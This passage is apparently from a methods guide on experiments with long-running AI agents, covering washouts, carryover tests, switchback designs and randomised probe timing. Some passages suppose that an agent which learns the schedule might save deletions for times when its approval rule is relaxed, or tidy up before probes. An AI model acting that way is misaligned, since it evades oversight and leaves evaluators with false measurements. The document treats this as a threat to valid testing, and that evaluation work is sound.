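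Many researchers don't explain why they chose a particular washout length. Sparrow and colleagues reviewed 36 crossover trials in Parkinson's disease. The 18 drug trials all had a washout, lasting from one day to 12 weeks, but only two justified its length. Of the other 18, which tested treatments such as exercise and brain stimulation, nine had no washout and nine had one but didn't justify its length. An agent's conditions are more like these treatments than like drugs, because they have no half-life to look up.

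An experimenter could instead count compactions and wait until a detail has only a 3 percent chance of surviving, about the share of a drug that remains after five half-lives. If a detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, that takes 33 compactions, more than the agent in the seven-day example makes all week. If the chance is 50 percent, it takes five compactions, or 30 hours. Ignoring data from the first day or so after a switch can therefore deal with fragile details but not durable ones.

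### Six ways to clear an agent's past

An agent's history is easier to edit than a patient's. The table compares six things an experimenter can do when switching conditions, based on how each one works.

| Method | Channels it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | None | Everything |
| Filler work | None, unless it triggers a compaction | Everything, plus traces of the filler |
| Forced compaction | Exact text in the context | Summary, notes, environment, other agents |
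| Fresh context, memory kept | Context and summary | Notes, environment, other agents |
| Restored files | Notes and files in the environment | Context, summary, other agents, outside services |
| Full reset of every agent | All five, where the experimenter controls them | Sent emails and other outside effects |

Waiting is the direct equivalent of a physical washout, but it is the least effective way to separate conditions, because text in the context does not fade with time. A pause is still useful for letting a program finish or an expected reply arrive before the next condition starts.

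Filler work, which means unrelated tasks given to the agent between the two conditions, pushes the old text further back, but distance alone did little to weaken the instruction in the test by Arike and colleagues. Filler mainly helps by bringing the next compaction closer, and the experimenter can also trigger a compaction directly. A forced compaction removes the exact words but leaves a summary. Min and colleagues found that it also disturbs the agent for a while, so the experimenter should ignore the first measurements afterwards.

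Starting a fresh context removes both the text and the summary, but the agent can still pick up the effects of the old condition from its notes. Restoring the memory and working files from a saved copy prevents this. Experimenters should also start a fresh context when they restore these files, because otherwise the agent will remember edits that no longer exist.

The experimenter should do the same thing at the switch in both orders. Any disturbance this causes by itself, such as a few clumsy actions after a compaction, then affects both groups at the same point and cancels as part of the period effect.

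### What a full reset costs

A full reset returns the agents, their notes and their environment to a saved point. If the experimenter stops the seven-day agent halfway through the week and resets it to its first morning, neither half gets past 14 compactions. The study then can't show which instruction holds up better on day six, which was a reason to run the agent for a week. The two halves also become separate runs of three and a half days each. They no longer share the events that made one run go well or badly, so the experimenter could just as well have started them in parallel.

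Saving the agent later keeps more of its history. For example, the experimenter could let each run work for three days under a neutral instruction and then save it. The agent then works under one instruction for two days, returns to the saved point, and works under the other for two days. As with copies, both conditions start from the same history. Each run uses seven days of agent time, but the agent never has more than five days of continuous work in its history.

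On a live system, the experimenter may be able to restore only the context and the memory files. Some carryover will probably remain, and the experimenter may be tempted to judge from the data whether it matters.

### The carryover test

Grizzle proposed a way to test for carryover in AB/BA trials in 1965. The researcher first tests whether the treatment effect differs between the two periods, which would indicate carryover. If the difference is not significant, the researcher pools the data from both periods; otherwise, the researcher uses only the first period, which carryover cannot affect.

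Testing for carryover can lead researchers to analyse outcomes from the same trial differently. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* tested for carryover by comparing patients' scores just before each treatment period. It found significant carryover on a calculation test, so it used only the first period for that outcome. It found no significant carryover on a letter-cancellation test and used the standard crossover analysis.

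Freeman showed in *The performance of the two-stage analysis of two-treatment, two-period crossover trials* (1989) that this procedure produces too many false positives, even when there is no carryover gap. The estimated gap is the second-period effect minus the first-period effect, so it tends to be large when the first-period effect is far from the truth by chance. When the estimated gap is large, the researcher discards the second period and reports the inaccurate first-period effect, with a confidence interval that doesn't account for this selection.

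The errors are much worse when there is real carryover, because the test often misses it and the researcher then pools biased data. Larger trials don't solve this, since the same problem then appears at smaller amounts of carryover. Freeman concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". More than 30 years later, Senn (2022) repeated the warning in *Viewpoint* and reported that researchers were still using the procedure.

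Liu and Zhang extended Freeman's result to groups of unequal size and to data that don't follow a normal distribution. They used the survey about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to see how often a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true effect. It did so 92.4 percent of the time when there was no difference, but only 43.3 percent of the time when there was a difference of 0.19 on the three-point scale.

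They also fixed the gap at 0.119 points, a figure from another survey experiment, and increased the number of people. The share of intervals containing the true effect fell to about 37 percent, then recovered only because a very large study almost always detects the gap and uses only the first period, so the second period adds nothing.

The harm comes from using the test to choose which result to report. An experimenter can avoid this by committing, before seeing the data, to report the first half.

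### Why a real gap often passes the test

Pooling subtracts one half of a run from the other, so the run's own peculiarity cancels. The carryover test has to add the two halves, so that peculiarity counts twice. With *n* runs split equally between the orders, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and *k* again standing for the variances of the two halves and their covariance, the estimated gap has a variance of

4(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 2*k*)/*n*,

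compared with 4*v*₁/*n* for the effect in the first half alone.

In the welfare survey, the gap had to be 1.71 times as large as a treatment effect to be equally easy to detect. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points in the first answers, or a gap of 0.34 points.

Liu and Zhang demonstrated the problem by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had been asked about "welfare" first, while leaving the other group's answers unchanged. The test still found no significant gap between the groups, so a researcher following Grizzle's procedure would have pooled the data. The estimated difference between the two wordings would then have shrunk from 0.278 points to about 0.178. Given the survey's precision, the test would detect a gap of this size slightly less than 40 percent of the time.

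A real trial of contact lenses shows the same weakness. Wang, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, report that 48 people rated their vision from 0 to 100 with a new lens and a control lens. In the first period, the new lens scored 24.6 points higher. The estimated carryover gap was 9.5 points, or about 40 percent of that lead, with a standard error of 12.9. The 95 percent interval runs from about −16 to 35 points, so the test does not detect carryover, but it also cannot rule out a carryover gap larger than the new lens's lead.

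The seven-day example with unequal carryover has a gap of −12 points. With 20 runs, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between the halves, the estimated gap has a standard error of 7.7, so the test would detect the gap about 30 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take nearly 70 runs, whereas about ten runs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting B's 20-point lead from the first half alone. Liu and Zhang show that the test for a gap is generally less powerful than the first-half comparison when a run's halves are positively correlated and the gap is no larger than the effect. Under those conditions, a study with enough runs to trust the test has little need to pool the halves, because the first half is generally enough to detect the effect.

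Sparrow and colleagues recommend skipping the test and always including a carryover term in the analysis. This removes the bias but gives up most of the benefit of the second period. In one of their simulations without carryover, the extra term cut the chance of detecting the treatment effect from 85 to 43 percent. In the lens trial, it gave an effect of 24.6 points, the same as the first-period result, with a slightly larger standard error. This loss is hard to avoid in an AB/BA design because, once the analysis allows for carryover of any size, the second-period data can't separate it from the treatment effect.

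### Justifying equal carryover in advance

Liu and Zhang recommend giving a substantive reason to expect a carryover gap close to zero, rather than testing for one, and then working out how large a gap would overturn the result. The experimenter should write down the reason before seeing any results. For example, two instructions of similar length and content might leave similar traces if the experimenter also starts a fresh context and restores the memory files at the switch.

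That argument is weak for the seven-day example if the memory files stay in place. Agents under B may copy the reason for the rule into their notes, so the experimenter should expect more carryover from B. Pooling would then probably understate B's lead.

Agents also allow a pilot study that would be impossible with patients. The experimenter starts several copies from one saved point, runs half under A and half under B, applies the planned reset, and then runs all of them under A. Any average difference between the two groups in this last stage comes from what the earlier instructions left behind. The experimenter should repeat the comparison with all the copies ending under B, because a note about the reason may help under A but add nothing under B.

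As with the carryover test, a pilot that finds no significant difference does not prove that the difference is zero. The pilot's confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of plausible differences. With six saved points, four copies per group and the same spread as in the earlier copying example, the interval would extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

### How large a gap would change the conclusion?

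A sensitivity analysis starts from the pooled estimate and asks what would happen if the gap had various sizes. If the pooled lead is *D* and the gap is *δ*, the corrected lead is *D* − *δ*/2. For a positive lead with standard error *s*, the smallest gap that would make it no longer significant is

2(*D* − *q* × *s*),

where *q* is the number of standard errors on each side of a 95 percent interval. It is 1.96 in a large study and 2.10 with 20 runs.

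Liu and Zhang applied this method to eight papers with significant pooled results. On average, the gap would have had to be 1.17 times the pooled effect to make the result non-significant, while the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times the effect in either direction. This suggests that the direction of those effects is right, but their exact size remains uncertain. The participants were people in social science experiments, so we can infer little from this result about how large the gap might be for agents that keep notes.

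In the seven-day example, B's pooled lead is 14 points with a standard error of 2.24. The lead would no longer be significant if A's carryover exceeded B's by at least 2 × (14 − 2.10 × 2.24), or about 19 points.

| Assumed gap | Corrected lead for B | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 20 | 15 to 25 |
| 0 | 14 | 9 to 19 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 5 to 14 |
| 19 | 4.5 | 0 to 9 |
| 28 | 0 | −5 to 5 |

A's carryover would have to exceed B's by 19 points before the experimenter could no longer say that B works better. B's carryover is expected to exceed A's, so that conclusion looks safe. The size of B's lead is much less certain. It would be 9.5 points if A's carryover exceeded B's by 9 points, and 20 points if B's exceeded A's by 12.

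The threshold should match the decision that depends on the result. If the company will adopt B only when it is confident of a gain of at least 5 points, a gap of about 9 is enough to change its choice. If the pilot can't rule out a gap that large, the experimenter should plan to base the decision on the first half alone. Choosing the analysis this way avoids the flaw in Grizzle's procedure, because the pilot uses different runs from the main study.

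## How often should one run switch between conditions?

An AB/BA design needs many runs, because each run switches conditions only once. An experimenter who has only one run but plenty of time, for example when the agent works on a company's live files, can use a switchback experiment instead. It switches that run between conditions many times, at randomised points, and compares the stretches under each condition.

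*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces switchback experiments to studies of dairy cows around 1940, in which researchers alternated each cow's diet. Ride-hailing companies now use the method to test prices, switching a whole city at once. If only half the drivers in a city got new prices, the other half would also be affected, because they all serve the same passengers. For the same reason, an experimenter could switch all the agents in a group together if they trade and talk with each other, as in the towns in Emergence World.

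### The effect of holding a condition steadily

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) divides a run into *T* periods, such as hours. An assignment path lists the condition in each period. With two conditions, A and B, four periods allow 16 paths, from AAAA to BBBB. Each path would produce its own scores, but the experimenter sees only the scores from the path used.

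Bojinov and colleagues assume that a score cannot depend on later conditions and that carryover lasts at most *m* periods. A score therefore depends only on the conditions in its own period and the *m* periods before it. With *m* = 1, the score in hour three is the same under ABBA as under BBBB, because hours two and three are under B in both.

The quantity they want to estimate is

*S* = average over periods *m* + 1 to *T* of [*Y*ₜ(B) − *Y*ₜ(A)],

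where *Y*ₜ(B) is the score in period *t* if the whole run had been under B, and *Y*ₜ(A) is the same for A. This is the effect of holding a condition steadily, which can differ from the effect of a brief exposure.

A condition's short-term and long-term effects can even have opposite signs. Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, describe a pricing change that puts passengers off immediately but gradually attracts more drivers. They also estimated curves showing how the effect changed with length of exposure in many earlier experiments on a ride-sharing platform, and 68 percent of the curves changed sign. Each curve came from one experiment in one market, so noise may explain some of these changes. An instruction to keep careful notes could similarly slow an agent in the first hour but save it time on the second day.

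### Where to flip the coin

A period is usable if it and the *m* periods before it were all under the same condition. Bojinov and colleagues estimate *S* with

(*w*ₘ₊₁*Y*ₘ₊₁ + … + *w*ₜ*Y*ₜ + … + *w*_T*Y*_T) / (*T* − *m*).

The weight *w*ₜ is zero if period *t* is not usable. If the period is usable under B, the weight is 1 divided by the probability that it would be usable under B. If it is usable under A, the weight is −1 divided by the probability that it would be usable under A. Usable periods that were unlikely to be usable therefore count for more, which makes the estimate correct on average over all the ways the coins could have landed.

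The experimenter flips a coin at chosen points and keeps the resulting condition until the next flip. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the points that give the smallest squared error in the worst case, assuming only that the scores have some upper and lower limit. They proved that the coin should be fair. Without carryover, it should be flipped every period. If the run lasts *n* times *m* periods, where *n* is a whole number of at least four, the flips should come at the start of periods

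1, 2*m* + 1, 3*m* + 1, …, (*n* − 2)*m* + 1.

Each stretch between flips therefore lasts *m* periods, except the first and last, which last 2*m* because a flip too close to either end would make periods unusable without adding a useful comparison. A middle stretch is usable only if the coin gave it the same condition as the stretch before, which happens half the time.

The table applies the theorem to the seven-day example, which has 168 hours. It assumes that carryover lasts either 6 hours (about one compaction) or a full day. A block here is *m* hours long, and the first block of the run never counts.

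| | *m* = 6 hours | *m* = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 26 | 5 |
| Length of stretches in hours | 12, then 24 stretches of 6, then 12 | 48, 24, 24, 24, 48 |
| Blocks that could be usable | 27 | 6 |
| Blocks usable on average | 14.5 | 4 |
| Hours usable on average | 87 | 96 |
| Chance that one instruction has no usable block | 0.4% | 31% |

The longer carryover leaves slightly more usable hours but far fewer separate comparisons. Nearly a third of the time, the experimenter would finish the week with no usable blocks under one of the instructions.

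The estimate also depends on how high the scores are overall. Suppose *m* is 24 hours and all five coins land on B. If the agent obeys the approval rule 80 percent of the time, the formula gives B a lead of 267 percentage points, although the largest possible lead is 100. Such results average out over many experiments, but an experimenter who runs only one can't rely on that.

Subtracting a fixed number from every score reduces the problem without changing the quantity being estimated. The number must be chosen in advance, for example 70 from a pilot run. The estimate in the unlucky case then falls to 33 points. If scores under both instructions always stay within 10 points of 70, the worst-case formula in the paper gives a standard deviation of about 8 points for *m* = 6 and 15 for *m* = 24. If both instructions have usable hours, the experimenter can instead compare the plain averages of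 those hours under each instruction.

### What happens if *m* is wrong

Flipping more often gives more independent comparisons but leaves fewer periods free of carryover. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a run of 120 periods in which carryover lasted two. In the worst case, their schedule had an average squared error of 26.8, compared with 27.9 for flipping every three periods and 33.7 for flipping every period. Slightly long blocks raised the error by only about 4%, while blocks that were much too short raised it by about a quarter.

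They also tested what happens when the experimenter plans for the wrong *m*. In one simulation, the condition added one point in the current period and in each of the next two, so the steady effect was 3 points.

| Carryover assumed | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period (too short) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 periods (correct) | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 periods (too long) | 3.0 | 11.9 |

Assuming too short a carryover made the estimate more precise but wrong on average. When the assumed carryover was too long, the estimate stayed correct on average, but its variance increased by half. According to the paper's introduction, inference stays valid either way, with a "minor increase in the variance", but the paper's results don't support this when *m* is too small. An experimenter who is unsure how long carryover lasts should therefore choose a larger *m* if the run is long enough.

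Bojinov and colleagues suggest estimating *m* by running two experiments on comparable units, or on two distant parts of the same run. One experiment assumes a short carryover and the other a longer one. If the shorter value is long enough, the two estimates of the effect should differ only by chance, so a significant difference means the value is too short.

Testing an assumed carryover length takes a lot of data. One recommendation is to make each experiment last more than 100 times the assumed carryover, which for a carryover of 6 hours means more than 25 days. Even that may be too little. When the true carryover was two periods, a simulated run of 1,020 periods failed to reject a carryover of one (p = 0.16), while a run of 2,010 periods gave p = 0.04. These are single simulated runs, so other runs of the same length could give different results.

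*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a different test that needs only one experiment. It checks whether scores late in one stretch still depend on the condition in an earlier stretch. The experimenter tries values of *m* from the shortest upwards and stops at the first one the test does not reject. The rejected values are too short, but the value where the test stops may also be too short, because the test can miss a real effect when there is too little data, as the carryover test for AB/BA designs can.

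### Carryover that fades gradually

Hu and Wager replace the fixed limit with an assumption that carryover shrinks by at least a constant proportion each period but never reaches zero. Because the assumption concerns probabilities, it covers both a sentence in the agent's context that gradually loses influence and a detail that each compaction has some chance of deleting.

Under this assumption, the typical error of a plain comparison of the average scores under A and B shrinks at best in proportion to *T*^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Without carryover, the error would shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/2), and halving it would take four times as much.

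Dropping the first few periods after each coin flip, called an analytic washout, can almost restore the faster rate if the difference between the conditions is about the same in the dropped periods as in the rest. For example, if the coin flips happen at midnight and the agent does its clean-up at 2 a.m. every night, dropping the first six hours would remove every clean-up from the data, and the result would describe only the agent's daytime work.

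Hu and Wager correct for this. Half the time, the coin leaves the condition unchanged, so the hours after the flip contain no carryover from the other condition. Their estimate gives these hours double weight to make up for the hours it drops after a switch. It converges at almost the faster rate even when the effect varies over time. In the example, it would use the clean-ups on nights when the instruction stayed the same.

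The researchers tested these methods on a simulated ride-sharing service that switched between two ways of assigning drivers. Each experiment had 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds, and they repeated it 100 times.

| Data used | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 | 78% |
| First 800 seconds of each block dropped | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 | 92% |
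| First 1,600 seconds dropped | 0.16 | 2.88 | 8.26 | 90% |
| Corrected estimate, 800 seconds | 0.40 | 2.75 | 7.66 | 92% |
| Only blocks that follow a block under the same condition | 0.48 | 3.75 | 14.11 | Not reported |

Dropping 800 seconds removed most of the bias and barely increased the standard error. The method in the last row, which resembles that of Bojinov and colleagues, also removed most of the bias, but it discarded so much data that its total error was slightly larger than with no correction.

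Hu and Wager chose 800 seconds by checking where the estimate stopped changing as they dropped more data. They advise using data from an earlier experiment to choose the cut-off, because choosing it from the data under analysis can invalidate the confidence intervals.

### Schedules without a fixed rhythm

Many switchbacks alternate between two conditions at equal intervals. Hu (2026) warns in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* that this schedule can line up with a daily cycle. If the agent in the seven-day example switched instructions every six hours without a coin flip, every day would follow the same ABAB pattern. The nightly clean-up would always fall under the same instruction, and anything unusual about that job would look like an effect of the instruction.

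Coin flips break this pattern. Hu found that randomizing the length of each stretch can do better still, provided the chance of switching depends on how long the current condition has lasted. In a simple version of his schedule with *m* = 6 hours, a new condition has about a 13 percent chance of ending within six hours. If it lasts beyond that, it continues for another seven hours on average. Occasional early switches waste some data but keep the schedule irregular.

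For long experiments, Hu's best schedule reduced the worst-case squared error by at least 32 percent compared with a coin flip every *m* periods. A schedule with a constant chance of switching did slightly worse than the coin flips in the limit, so random timing alone did not produce this gain. In a simulation lasting 50 times the carryover, strict alternation was very accurate for most cycles in the scores but had very large errors when a cycle matched the schedule. An experimenter who doesn't know all of an agent's cycles can't tell which case applies.

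Earlier data can help in choosing a schedule. Xiong and colleagues tested candidate schedules on historical data from the ride-sharing platform, adding effects based on its earlier experiments. The best schedule used random intervals between switches, averaging twice the platform's usual length, and reduced the mean squared error by 33 percent. Balancing the conditions across times of day and days of the week helped most. The average interval length mattered less, and the exact switching times mattered least.

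An experimenter could do the same with logs from earlier agent runs, which show when compactions and clean-ups happen and how much obedience varies from hour to hour. The logs would show how long an instruction's effects last only if those runs had also switched instructions. If they hadn't, the experimenter could measure this with a few pilot runs that do.

### Several runs at once

With several runs, the experimenter can balance the conditions across runs as well as over time. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero et al., 2025) describes such a design for products in an online shop. At every step, a fixed share of the products receives the new treatment, and each product receives it equally often over the experiment. In simulations and on real sales data, this design gave more precise estimates than randomising each product independently at every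 step.

With ten agent runs, five would be under each instruction at any time, and each run would spend half the week under each instruction. If obedience fell on day six in all ten runs, it would fall equally under both instructions. The design assumes that one agent's instruction does not affect the other agents, so it suits ten separate runs but not ten agents in the same town.

*Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next assignments. At each period, the design redraws the random assignment until the two groups have similar past scores. When carryover lasts one period, it does this separately for units that were last under A and units that were last under B, so that the groups that stayed under the same condition are comparable. The benefit depends on how well past scores predict later ones and on how strong the carryover is.

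### Where agents break the assumptions

All these methods require carryover to end or fade during the run. A memory file can make carryover last the whole run, so Friday's score under A can still depend on Monday's instruction. Hu and Wager explicitly exclude effects that persist or build up, and Bojinov and colleagues warn that their estimate becomes very noisy when *m* is close to the length of the run. With *m* = 42 hours, their schedule for the week has only two coin flips, so there is a 50% chance that the agent never switches conditions.

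The experimenter could restore the memory files and start a fresh context at every coin flip, including flips that leave the instruction unchanged. That would shorten the carryover, but as with other resets, the agent would never build up a long history.

Hours may also be the wrong unit, since text in the context does not fade while an agent waits. Liu and Zhong measure periods in ride requests, and an experimenter could use an agent's steps or compactions. In their example, 20,000 requests fall into 20 blocks, which gives only 20 independent assignments. An agent's steps are likewise not independent observations, even if a run has thousands of them.

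Measuring blocks in compactions causes a problem if the instruction affects how often the agent compacts. For example, if the agent writes more under B and compacts every five hours instead of six, blocks of one compaction each would give B less clock time than A. An average over compactions would also measure something different from an average over hours. The experimenter should choose the unit before the run and report how much work and time each condition received.

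Agents may also react to the schedule itself. If an agent finds out that the approval rule is relaxed at certain times, it might save its deletions for those times, which would break the assumption that later conditions can't affect earlier scores. Keeping the schedule outside the agent's files and flipping each coin only when needed makes the timing harder to learn. Even so, after a dozen switches the agent might treat every instruction as temporary. Its behaviour under B would then differ from that of an agent that had worked under B all week, however long the experimenter waited after each switch.

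The people who work with the agent adapt too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two chatbots that write emails. One is at least as good as the other at both routine and difficult requests, but its good early answers encourage people to send it harder ones, so its overall success rate is lower (about 81 percent, compared with 87 percent). In the seven-day example, colleagues who see the agent asking for approval might trust it with riskier folders and might keep doing so after the switch back to A.

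Dropping the first hours after a switch does not remove this problem. Li points out that doing so gives more weight to later requests, when people have had more time to adapt. In her simplified mathematical model, the variance of the estimate falls as a conversation gets longer if the feedback between user and model is weak, but grows if it is strong. When feedback is strong, starting more conversations is better than extending the ones already running.

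### When to choose another design

A switchback makes most sense when the experimenter cannot copy or split the system, each condition's effects fade soon after a switch, and the run lasts many times longer than this carryover. Turning a search tool on and off for an agent that handles unrelated customer questions could meet these requirements, if the agent keeps no notes between questions.

If the experimenter can copy the agent and its environment, running copies under different conditions is usually better than switching conditions within one run. Copies give a comparison at every saved point and avoid the risk that coin flips leave one condition without usable data. Separate parallel runs are better when an effect builds up over days.

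In the seven-day example, the memory files make a switchback a poor choice. The experimenter can instead use copies to compare the two instructions over 12 hours, and separate runs to compare them over the full week. If the live system rules out copies and only one run is possible, a switchback can still show how obedience changes after each switch, but not how an agent would have behaved after a whole week under either instruction.

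## When should probes be sent, so that they do not fall into step with the agent?

A regular probing schedule, like a regular switching schedule, can line up with an agent's daily cycle. This can happen even in a run with only one condition, and it can create a false trend in the results.

### The cycles in a long run

Compaction has no fixed interval because it depends on the amount of text. With the default trigger of 150,000 tokens, an agent that adds 25,000 tokens an hour would compact about every six hours, but less often if it slowed down. Developers can set the trigger as low as 50,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. Anthropic's system can also clear old tool results, which adds a second cycle. The default threshold for clearing is 100,000 input tokens.

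Behaviour may change before a compaction as well as after it. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, compacts by default when the context window is 90 percent full. Inspect can first warn the model to save important information to its memory files, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

The number of compactions can differ even when the agent and its tasks stay the same. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept one coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent compacted 1.01 times per task with the best summariser and 1.13 with the worst.

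Other cycles follow the clock. The agent software OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some login methods, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can set a fixed interval or let the model choose a delay of one minute to one hour after each round of work. Nightly jobs usually follow the computer's local time. Some scheduled tasks run only while the user's computer is awake and the app is open, so their timing also depends on the user's working hours.

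Outside services have daily cycles too. Kumar, Monrose and Reiter used the daily traffic patterns of Internet servers to decide when to measure them. An agent that relies on such servers, or on colleagues who work only during the day, has a different environment at night.

### How a fast cycle turns into a slow trend

Suppose that in the seven-day example the agent compacts exactly every six hours. It obeys the approval rule 60 percent of the time around each compaction and 80 percent midway between compactions, rising and falling smoothly between those levels. The average stays at 70 percent throughout the week, and instructions A and B work equally well.

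Probes sent every six hours would give steady results, as in the earlier example, at a level between 60 and 80 percent, depending on when the first probe was sent.

Now suppose the probes come every 6.1 hours, starting at a compaction. Each one comes 0.1 hours later in the cycle than the last.

| Probe | Hours into the run | Hours since compaction | Obedience (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
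| 8 | 42.7 | 0.7 | 63 |
| 15 | 85.4 | 1.4 | 69 |
| 22 | 128.1 | 2.1 | 76 |
| 28 | 164.7 | 2.7 | 80 |

Obedience seems to improve by 20 points over the week. If the first probe had come midway between compactions, obedience would have seemed to fall by 20 points instead. In a run with condition A in the first half and condition B in the second, the false rise would make B seem about 12 points ahead.

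The general rule uses frequencies, which are cycles per hour. If the true frequency is *f* and the experimenter sends *f*ₛ probes per hour, the apparent frequency is

*f*′ = |*f* − *k* × *f*ₛ|,

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*ₛ. Here *f* is 1/6, *f*ₛ is 1/6.1 and *k* is 1, so *f*′ is 1/366. The six-hour cycle appears as a wave lasting 366 hours. A week covers less than half of that wave, which is why it can pass for steady drift.

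| Time between probes | Apparent length of a six-hour cycle |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 hours (correct) |
| 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 5 hours | 30 hours |
| 5.9 hours | 354 hours |
| 6 hours | No cycle visible |
| 6.1 hours | 366 hours |
| 24 hours | No cycle visible |

Equally spaced probes can show a cycle correctly only if there are more than two per cycle, so the cycle's frequency must be below half the probing frequency (the Nyquist frequency). A six-hour cycle would need probes less than three hours apart, or more than 56 a week. A sharp dip that lasts an hour after each compaction would need even closer probes. Since each in-line probe may change the agent, probing often enough to see the cycle could do more harm than the aliasing.

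Sound engineers avoid aliasing by filtering out fast vibrations before they sample a signal. Roughan points out in *A Comparison of Poisson and Uniform Sampling for Active Measurements* that this is impossible when each measurement is an experiment, because there is no signal to filter until the experiment has run. An agent's log partly avoids the problem. Researchers can use it to calculate the share of a day's deletions for which the agent asked approval, which covers every part of the cycle in which the agent deleted something.

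Aliasing can also bias a comparison between conditions probed on the same schedule. Suppose the agent compacts every six hours under condition A but every five under condition B, because it writes more under B. Probes every six hours then always land on the same point in A's cycle but on five different points in B's. If A's probes all land on the low point, A scores 60 percent and B scores 70, although both average 70 over a full cycle.

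Real compactions are less regular than this. If the interval between them has a standard deviation of one hour, the timing error grows to about three hours, or half a cycle, after nine compactions. A six-hour probing schedule would therefore fall out of step with the compactions after about two days. Nightly jobs and timed wake-ups do not drift like this, so they are more likely to cause lasting aliasing.

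### Three objections to regular probes

Network engineers faced the same choice when they measured Internet delays by sending test packets. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (RFC 2330; Paxson, Almes and colleagues, 1998) gives three objections to regular timing.

Probes sent at regular times can synchronize with a cycle in the system, as in the examples above. They can also be anticipated, and part of a network could behave differently when a measurement is due. Likewise, an agent that receives a tidying request at nine every morning could record the pattern in its notes and take more care at nine.

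Their third objection is that regular disturbances can build up, because they can pull the system into step with the measurements. Compaction could cause this in an agent. Suppose ordinary work fills the context in 6.3 hours, and each probe adds as much text as half an hour of work. Probes sent every six hours would at first arrive at different points in the cycle. Eventually one would arrive when the context was nearly full and trigger a compaction. Six hours later the context would be nearly full again, so the next probe would trigger another. From then on every probe would come just before a compaction, even though the two intervals started out different.

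### Ways to vary the timing

The simplest remedy is to start each run's regular schedule at a random time. Over many runs, the probes then cover every part of the agent's cycle equally. But if the cycle is exactly six hours long, probes sent every six hours still reach the agent at the same point in the cycle throughout a run, so a random start does little for an experimenter with few runs.

Jitter means moving each probe by a random amount. If the experimenter moves six-hourly probes by up to 30 minutes either way, the probes cover one hour of the six-hour cycle and miss the other five. To cover the whole cycle, the jitter has to span six hours. A scheduler's built-in jitter may not be random. Claude Code delays recurring tasks to spread the load on Anthropic's servers, but a task with equal intervals runs the same number of minutes late every time.

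Another option is to divide the run into equal blocks and choose one random time within each. With six-hour blocks, a probe is equally likely to come at any point in a six-hour cycle, and every day gets one probe in each quarter. The gap between neighbouring probes can range from almost nothing to almost 12 hours.

With Poisson timing, the chance of a probe in the next minute does not depend on how long ago the last one came. If probes come every six hours on average, there is a 15 percent chance of one within the next hour, whether the last probe came five minutes or two days ago. An agent that had worked out the average rate still could not predict when the next probe would come.

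To generate the schedule, Paxson and colleagues draw random numbers *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on between 0 and 1, and convert each into a gap with

*E*ᵢ = −ln(*U*ᵢ)/*λ*,

where *λ* is the average number of probes per hour. With *λ* = 1/6, the draws 0.80, 0.35 and 0.05 give gaps of 1.3, 6.3 and 18.0 hours. The probes come 1.3, 7.6 and 25.6 hours into the run.

The experimenter should compute all these times before the run and keep to them. If the program instead waits for the agent to answer before starting the next gap, it adds the answering time to each gap. With 20-minute answers, an average of six hours between probes becomes 6 hours 20 minutes, and an instruction that slows the answers would reduce the number of probes. Paxson and colleagues warn that with a fixed schedule, Poisson timing occasionally makes two measurements overlap and interfere with each other.

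They also give a version with a fixed number of probes, in which the experimenter draws all the times at random from the whole run. For 28 probes in the seven-day example, the experimenter would draw 28 random moments between hour 0 and hour 168. The true Poisson schedule would give 28 on average, but the number would often be as low as 23 or as high as 33. Fixing the number makes the timing slightly more predictable to anyone who knows the number, because they can tell when no more probes will come.

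| Schedule averaging one probe every six hours | Gaps | Points covered in an exact six-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, random start | 6 hours | One per run |
| Regular, moved by up to 30 minutes | 5 to 7 hours | One hour out of six |
| One random time per six-hour block | 0 to 12 hours | All |
| Poisson | No limit | All |

### Why Poisson timing gives a fair average

The main argument for Poisson timing is a theorem called PASTA, for "Poisson arrivals see time averages". It holds that the fraction of Poisson measurements made while a system is in a given state approaches the fraction of time the system spends in that state. If the approval rule stays in the agent's context for 70 percent of the run, about 70 percent of a large number of Poisson-timed probes will come while the rule is there.

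Roughan sketches the proof. Cut a run of length *t* into *n* tiny slices. The expected number of probes in each slice is *λt*/*n*, whatever state the agent is in when the slice begins. The expected number of probes that find the agent in state X is therefore

*λ* × (expected time in state X).

The expected total number of probes is *λt*. Dividing the expected number of probes that find the agent in state X by this total gives the expected fraction of time that the agent spends in X.

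The argument depends on a condition called lack of anticipation, which requires the number of probes about to arrive to be independent of the agent's present state. The condition fails if the experimenter holds back a probe because the agent is busy, or if the agent finds the schedule and tidies up before each probe. Claude Code's self-chosen wake-ups are unsuitable for probing because the model sets each delay according to what it has just seen, which violates the condition.

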